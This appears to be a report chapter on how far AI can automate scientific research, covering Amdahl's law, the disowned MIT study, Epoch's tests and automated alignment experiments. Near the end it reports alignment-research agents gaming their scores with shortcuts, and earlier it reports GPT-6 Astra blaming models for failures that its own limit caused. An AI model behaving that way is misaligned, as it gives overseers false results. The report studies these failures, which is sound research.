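| Change | Hypothesis | Design | Execution | Analysis | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
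| None | 10 | 15 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Hypothesis work ten times faster | 1 | 15 | 50 | 25 | 91 |
| Analysis ten times faster | 10 | 15 | 50 | 2.5 | 77.5 |
| Execution ten times faster | 10 | 15 | 5 | 25 | 55 |
| Instant execution | 10 | 15 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Everything except execution ten times faster | 1 | 1.5 | 50 | 2.5 | 55 |

Making execution ten times faster does not even halve the length of the project. Making it instant saves only another five days, because the other phases still take 50. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a phase takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

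1 − f + f / s

With f = 0.5 and s = 10, the project takes 0.55 of its original time, or 55 days instead of 100. Analysis still takes 25 days, but its share of the total rises from a quarter to 45 per cent, so it becomes the best place to look for further savings.

The last row of the table is closer to biology, where an agent can read and write quickly but cells still need time to grow. Clinical trials are an extreme case. Kapoor and colleagues describe the argument that faster drug discovery will not help patients much sooner because trials take years. They agree that trials are a bottleneck but argue that the discussion should go on to ask whether testing itself could be faster, for example by doing some of it in simulations.

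The arithmetic leaves out quality, which can matter more than speed. Suppose the project needs four rounds of 100 days each. Running experiments ten times faster cuts the total from 400 days to 220. Better hypotheses that halve the number of rounds cut it to 200, even if each phase takes as long as before. The 10 days spent on a hypothesis therefore affect the total more than their share of the time suggests. Fast execution also saves less time if it introduces errors. If these take 20 days to find, each round takes 75 days instead of 55.

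### Using predictions to choose what to test

In *Artificial intelligence and scientific discovery* (2024), the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl model how better hypotheses reduce the number of tests needed. They treat research as a search through a huge number of possible combinations, such as molecules or materials. Testing is expensive, so the researcher ranks the candidates by how likely they are to work and tests them in that order. The ranking traditionally comes from theory or intuition, but an AI model can also produce it.

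They describe a ranking by its hazard function. The hazard hₙ is the probability that the nth test succeeds if all the earlier ones have failed. The chance of at least one success in N tests is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_N)

With a good ranking, the first tests have a high chance of success, so successes tend to come early. If those tests fail and the chance of success falls far enough, the next test is no longer worth its cost and the researcher should stop.

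Suppose there are 100 candidates and exactly one works. An AI model has a 60 per cent chance of ranking it among the top ten, but the order within the top ten and within the other 90 is random. The benefit of this ranking depends on how many tests the laboratory can run.

| Tests the laboratory can run | Chance of success, random order | Chance of success, AI ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 12% |
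| 10 | 10% | 60% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

With two tests, the ranking adds 10 percentage points, and with ten tests it adds 50. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl draw the same general lesson from their model, that better predictions and greater testing capacity can make each other more valuable. A laboratory that buys an AI model without expanding its testing capacity may therefore see little of the potential gain. If the laboratory can test everything, the ranking no longer affects whether it succeeds, but it still saves time by reducing the average number of tests needed, in this example from 50.5 to 25.5.

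The model gives a reason to automate hypothesis discovery even though that phase takes little time. It applies best when researchers can list the candidates in advance and a test clearly identifies success. It is less useful for the yeast agent, whose list might not include the right explanation.

### A study that MIT disowned

For about six months, researchers seemed to have strong evidence from a real laboratory for some of these ideas. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper reported that a large American company had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for proposing new materials, with teams getting access in random order.

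According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents, and product innovation rose by 17 per cent. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little. The paper attributed this gap to AI taking over much of idea generation, which made the ability to judge which ideas were worth testing more valuable. The paper received wide press coverage and praise from two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor.

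In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research. It asked for the paper to be removed from a preprint server and withdrawn from consideration at an economics journal. MIT said the author was no longer at the university but did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy.

The paper had seemed unusually valuable because randomly assigned access to the tool would have separated the effect of AI from differences between the teams, and because the results appeared to follow ideas all the way to patents and products. Without it, there is much less evidence about how automated hypothesis generation affects the output of a whole laboratory. Successes such as Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs do not provide that evidence, because nobody compared them with what similar scientists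 would have found without the system.

MIT's decision does not show that the paper's conclusions were false. AI may well make good judgement more valuable, and the model of prioritised search gives a reason to expect better predictions to help. But the 44 per cent figure should not count as evidence, nor should any later estimate that depends on it.

### What happens in practice

More recent evidence from working organisations mostly concerns AI research, where experiments run on computers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna (that is, to train it further after its initial training). OpenAI said this had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the company's 81-page system card, a technical document about its models, does not mention Sol's contribution.

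Saving several weeks would be substantial, but OpenAI has an interest in reporting such a saving, and the figure does not show which phases the model handled. Researchers can also measure post-training against a fixed test, so the verifier account would predict success there.

In October, the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards Epoch expects of human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgement. For example, Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced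 a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

Two of the findings bear on the difficulty ratings. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out. Zhou and colleagues rank the difficulty of those two activities the other way round. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra also set too low a limit on how much text the models under study could produce, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own limit had caused them.

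Later versions of both models also fell short. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including those two, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

With a score of 65 per cent, like those in October, a model may save less than 65 per cent of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that a person must still find and fix the mistakes, and the missing items may be the hardest ones. The benefit can therefore come suddenly, once a model is reliable enough that nobody has to redo its work. This has already happened with basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on its first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that step and has dropped it from the test. Because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered, the test's average score will understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

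## Where human judgement is still needed, and why

People give four reasons for keeping scientists involved in automated research: scientists decide which problems matter, know things about laboratory work that nobody has written down, answer for the consequences, and check the results. When Epoch's staff gave their own work to AI models, a person still had to find and fix the mistakes.

Some of these reasons depend on what AI systems cannot yet do, so better systems could remove them. Others depend on who has the right to make a decision or who takes the blame if it goes wrong, and a more capable system would not change that by itself.

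### Choosing which problems matter

Even highly automated research usually starts from a problem that a person has chosen. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of solid electrolytes, which could replace the liquid in lithium batteries. The program MatterGen can propose materials with the properties its user specifies. But a good electrolyte has to conduct lithium ions, stay stable where it touches the electrodes and be practical to manufacture. Someone has to judge which of these requirements is holding batteries back, and MatterGen's proposals depend on that judgement.

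Bisht and colleagues worry that AI also distorts human judgement by drawing scientists towards problems with plenty of data and a clear measure of success. They cite Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. Those differences may partly reflect which scientists take up AI. But the adoption of AI was also associated with a 4.6 per cent narrower range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. This narrowing complicates the argument that people should choose the problems, because people chose the problems in these papers.

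King divides the importance of a question into its importance for knowledge and its importance for society. The first is how much an answer would reduce uncertainty, connect fields or make new experiments possible. An AI system can estimate this, and its estimates may improve. The second depends on whose needs come first, for example when deciding whether a neglected disease deserves money more than one that is profitable to treat. King calls that a political and ethical decision. An AI system would have no authority to make it, even if it could predict the effects of each choice very accurately.

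Bisht and colleagues suggest improving the first kind of judgement by training models on public reviews of research proposals, which record what experts thought before anyone knew the results. Such reviews may be a poor guide, since Si and colleagues found that experts' ratings of ideas were only weakly related to how the ideas turned out.

Researchers may also get worse at choosing which questions to pursue. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, cite a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao about a "flattening of the difficulty profile" of a field. If researchers can hand both easy and hard questions to an AI, they may lose their feel for which ones are difficult and which would lead to real advances.

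### Twelve models with similar ideas

Bisht and colleagues tested whether a research group could widen its choice of hypotheses by consulting several AI models. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the same 50 papers from a workshop on AI for materials and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*, and asked for a new hypothesis that went beyond each paper. Each model answered ten times per paper.

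The researchers converted each hypothesis into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the cosine similarity between pairs. This is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. They also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains:

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the similarity table after dividing each entry by the number of hypotheses. For ten hypotheses, V is 1 if they are all identical and 10 if they are all unrelated.

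| Comparison | Materials papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, same model and same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity, different companies' models and same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Similarity, different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Distinct ideas in ten answers from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Distinct ideas in ten answers from ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Distinct ideas in ten answers about ten papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

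Asking ten models instead of one added less than one distinct idea. Bisht and colleagues suspect the cause is preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly and so towards familiar ones. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but does not test it, because it did not compare models before and after such training.

The prompt also encouraged similar answers, because it required the models to build on a gap or open question identified in the paper, and many papers name only a few. More importantly, no scientists did the same task, so the experiment can't show whether ten people would have produced a wider range of answers.

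### Knowledge that papers leave out

Bisht and colleagues identify two kinds of knowledge that a model can't get from the published literature. One is the tacit knowledge of people who work in laboratories. In battery research, this includes which recipes tend to produce unwanted by-products and which conductivity readings come from the shape of the sample instead of the material. The other is knowledge of failures. Several groups may have tried a material and given up on it without publishing anything.

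A machine might still be able to learn tacit knowledge even if, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued, people cannot fully put it into words, because a machine can learn from images and measurements as well as text. Bisht and colleagues propose filming experiments and having experienced researchers annotate the videos. Some of the missing knowledge is also easy to state once someone notices it, like the rule about the short lead in Collins's laser study.

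Evidence on failed experiments suggests that much of this gap comes from a shortage of data. In 2016, Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on one laboratory's records, including unpublished failed attempts. The model beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making a family of vanadium compounds. Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues found that models trained on published reactions had average errors of 15 per cent or more, compared with about 5 per cent for models trained on experiments that varied the conditions systematically. When they altered a good dataset so that successes were as common as in the literature, the correlation between predicted and actual results fell from 0.78 to 0.49.

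Toniato and colleagues tested how much failed reactions help in training a predictive model when successful ones are rare. Their starting model predicted reactions in one family with 52.9 per cent accuracy. Ordinary training on 22 successful reactions raised this to 54.9 per cent, while a method that also used 748 artificial examples of failure raised it to 58.6 per cent. With 220 successes, ordinary training did better than the method that used failures, so records of failure seem most useful in areas where little has worked yet.

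Automated laboratories can save a record of every attempt. But a log may show only that the software sent a robot the command to dispense 100 microlitres. King points out that a balance or flow sensor gives better evidence that the robot did so. A technician might also notice a problem, such as a bubble in the tube, so a laboratory without technicians needs enough sensors to detect what they would have noticed.

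The argument from tacit knowledge therefore depends on what machines can currently do. King describes the strengths of human scientists in general as "present tendencies rather than permanent boundaries". Bisht and colleagues are less optimistic about current designs, but they also think autonomous AI scientists are possible. They and King disagree mainly about how to build them. King thinks machines can already do the separate parts of research and that the main problem is joining them. Bisht and colleagues think larger models and better scaffolds will not be enough without new training data and a lasting record of what the system believes. Their claim about scaffolds is based partly on work by Ríos-García and colleagues, who compared only two simple and very similar scaffolds.

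### A conference with AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, provides evidence of how people and AI divide whole projects. Every paper had to have an AI as its main author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48.

The human co-authors had to disclose how much of the work AI had done in developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analysing the results, and writing. For each stage they chose one of four categories, from at least 95 per cent human to at least 95 per cent AI. People did more of the work on hypotheses and experimental design, and AI did more of the analysis and writing.

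| AI's share at all four stages | Submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95 per cent | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| At least half | 56.7% | 55.3% |

Bianchi and colleagues take the drop in the first row as a sign that better work tended to involve people more. The percentages imply that about 59 submissions were almost entirely AI-driven and that seven of these were accepted, a rate of roughly 12 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent for the others. If AI's share had made no difference, so few acceptances would still have occurred about one time in ten. The second row hardly changes, so the results give little reason to think that papers did worse when AI did most of the work.

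Self-reporting adds more uncertainty. It is hard to say what 95 per cent of a hypothesis means, and two authors could describe the same project differently. An author who ran an agent 20 times and submitted the best paper would have made an important choice that might not appear in any of the four categories. Authors at a conference for AI-led research may also have wanted to emphasise AI's role.

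Authors also decided how much to intervene, so the conference cannot show that removing people caused quality to decline. More careful authors may have both intervened more and picked better problems, in which case the intervention itself might have added little. Bisht and colleagues cite the conference as a "controlled study" in which quality declined under full automation, but nobody assigned projects to different levels of human involvement.

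Acceptance at the conference also depended partly on scores from language models. Three models reviewed every submission, and only the 79 with an average score of at least 4 out of 6 went to a human expert, so the models rejected more than two thirds of the submissions before any expert saw them.

### What human checking adds

Automation works best where a verifier is available. Elsewhere, a person often has to decide whether a claim is sound, but that helps only if the person has enough time and skill and is willing to disagree.

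Lotz and Wenzel give the example of an AI literature search that returns 10 to 50 papers in ten minutes. At half an hour per paper, reading 50 takes 25 hours. This reading is hard to skip, because current models with web search often cite a real and relevant paper that does not support the claim. Lotz and Wenzel report this error in roughly a quarter to a half of citations. At Agents4Science, an automatic check found no match for at least one reference in about 56 per cent of submissions. That check looks for papers that may not exist, so it would miss the more common error of citing a real paper that does not support the claim.

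Another problem is that people tend to trust automated systems too much and confirm their decisions, which psychologists call automation complacency. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false. A reviewer who catches three quarters of them leaves five in the report. If a long run of correct results makes the reviewer less careful, and they catch only a quarter, 15 remain, and the reviewer's signature on the report doesn't show the difference.

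King cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) that combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Losses were most common in decision-making tasks, while combinations were more likely to do well in creating content. When the AI was better than the person, human involvement often reduced performance. The analysis covers many kinds of task, so it does not measure how well scientists check research, but it does undermine the assumption that a human reviewer always makes the result safer.

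Chess went through a similar change, according to King. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which people played with help from programs. The human could contribute strategy while the program handled tactics. As programs improve, the human's contribution can become useless or harmful. King expects the division of work in science to shift similarly, at a different pace in each field. Science is harder to judge than chess, though, because a chess game ends with a clear winner.

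AI reviewers are not yet a reliable replacement for human ones. The three models at Agents4Science had the same instructions but gave average scores of 2.30 (GPT-5), 3.0 (Claude Sonnet 4) and 4.23 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Their scores differed from the human experts' scores by an average of 0.91, 1.09 and 2.73 points respectively. Gemini's review called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had reported only their favourable results. The models were more useful for finding internal contradictions, such as a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. All three models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

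Human reviewers may also become less skilled. Junior scientists learn partly by doing routine work such as cleaning data and preparing samples, and King warns that if AI takes over all of it, they may never learn to recognise a misleading analysis. Lotz and Wenzel raise the same concern, and Bisht and colleagues want trainees to keep running experiments by hand even when a model predicts the outcome correctly. The concern is reasonable, but none of these authors measures a loss of skill among scientists. One way to measure this would be to plant errors in AI-written analyses and test whether researchers trained with AI find fewer of them than researchers trained without it.

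### Answering for the consequences

An AI system cannot lose its job or professional licence, or compensate anyone it harms, so King concludes that people and institutions must remain responsible. The scientist who takes the final step should not bear all the blame, because the model's developer may have known about a fault or the laboratory may have neglected its safety equipment. King would assign responsibility according to who controlled the action, who could have foreseen the risk and who could have prevented the harm. Institutions should settle this before a system starts work, including who approves each kind of experiment and who can stop it.

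This argument would still hold if AI improved, but it requires less human work than it may seem to. A hospital laboratory can take responsibility for its blood analyser's results without repeating every test by hand, because its staff have validated the machine against reference samples. Lotz and Wenzel compare research agents to these analysers, but note that an analyser has a fixed task, whereas an agent gets a different task each time. They suggest validating the agent's individual tools and having people check how it combined them.

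Lotz and Wenzel also argue that only someone who can check a result can bear responsibility for it. Accountability would then depend partly on people's ability to check results. If a scientist signs off on work that nobody can follow, a journal or a court knows whom to pursue, but readers gain no reason to believe the result.

Patent law can require a human inventor even when an AI system is capable of making the discovery. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that an AI system could not be an inventor under British law, and the United States also requires a human inventor. A valuable discovery made with little human input may therefore be hard to patent unless legislators change these rules.

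### Five levels of autonomy

Zhou and colleagues describe the changing division of work as five levels.

| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-led | Uses tools for predictable tasks | Lead the research and do the creative work |
| 2. AI-augmented | Also helps with hypotheses and experimental design | Lead and choose the direction |
| 3. Full collaboration | Shares every task | Share every task |
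| 4. AI-led hybrid | Leads hypothesis discovery, experimental design and tool use | Share in tool creation and analysis |
| 5. Full autonomy | Runs the process from an abstract goal to a validated finding | No necessary part in the research |

At Level 4, people still take part in the analysis, even though analysis has a low difficulty rating, because Zhou and colleagues want people to vouch for the findings using their own judgement. That reason could apply even if the agent were good at analysis.

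On this reading, the levels combine what an agent can do with where people want a check. At Level 5, however, people no longer take part in the analysis because the agent is capable enough, and Zhou and colleagues do not explain who would then vouch for the findings.

Agents4Science authors divided the work differently from Level 4, giving AI more of the analysis and keeping more of the hypothesis work for themselves. This matches the difficulty ratings, but it may be risky, since interpretation was the least accurate part of Kosmos's reports.

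King's scale measures only how much people intervene, so a very capable system might stay at a low level for reasons of safety or law. At Level 4, people still set the goals, resources and ethical limits, and decide when they will review the work. In Wik's Chalmers announcement, King and a co-author expect AI to support scientists for now, not replace them.

### Automated alignment research

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, is hard to automate. Anthropic calls measuring its success "enormously challenging". The AI agents doing the research may also have some of the faults they are supposed to correct. Two experiments in 2026 made the problem easier by using questions whose answers could be clearly scored.

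In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This is a stand-in for people supervising an AI that is smarter than they are. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (S − W) / (T − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, T is the strong model's accuracy when trained on the correct answers, and S is the strong model's accuracy when trained with the new method. If W were 60 per cent and T were 80 per cent, a PGR of 0.23 would mean S was 64.6 per cent, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean S was 79.4 per cent.

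Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods that others had published and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents, because they could invent new methods and submit unlimited attempts for scoring, while the researchers only tuned existing methods. Even so, the agents clearly made rapid progress on this problem.

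The methods did not always transfer. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the method badly.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often right. In coding, they grouped solutions by the AI model that wrote them and worked out which groups tended to be correct. Wen and colleagues therefore used these two tasks only to test whether methods transferred. They think the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can improve without cheating or overfitting.

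Human direction helped when it gave each agent a different line of research to start with. The group improved faster and finished with a higher score. Without this direction, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches. But in early trials, making agents follow a workflow designed by people often reduced their performance.

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small model's results on three to five benchmarks at once. Progress on each benchmark was measured from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (a perfect result). The score was the geometric mean of these values, so agents could not do well if they neglected one benchmark. For all ten problems,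 the highest-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop them. These ideas covered seven of the problems, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the participants could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

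A fairer test of human guidance, in August, compared 30 runs that started from one of the human ideas with 30 where the agents chose their own direction. The two sets performed about equally well. This differs from the April result, perhaps because all the August agents began with a shared survey of the literature.

The August experiment also suggests that current models can produce less narrow ideas when required to. In two extra runs, agents could use only methods that a language model rated as sufficiently novel. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. People might rate the ideas differently.

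Review becomes a bottleneck because human time costs far more than agent time. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computers used for training, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. If a person then spent an hour on each of 150 methods, the review would cost $22,500. To make review easier, each agent had to write a short paper before seeing its results, and an AI monitor checked that the code matched the description. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have missed the same things they did.

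Both experiments leave out the hardest part of alignment research. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people may not notice the errors. One such task is finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. In the April experiment, the researchers had the correct answers and hid them from the agents. People supervising a system with more knowledge than they have would not have the correct answers, so they could not calculate T or the PGR. They would have to judge whether a method that worked in tests would also work on that system. Human judgement is hardest to replace in that decision, but it is also hard to rely on, because people could not check the answers either.
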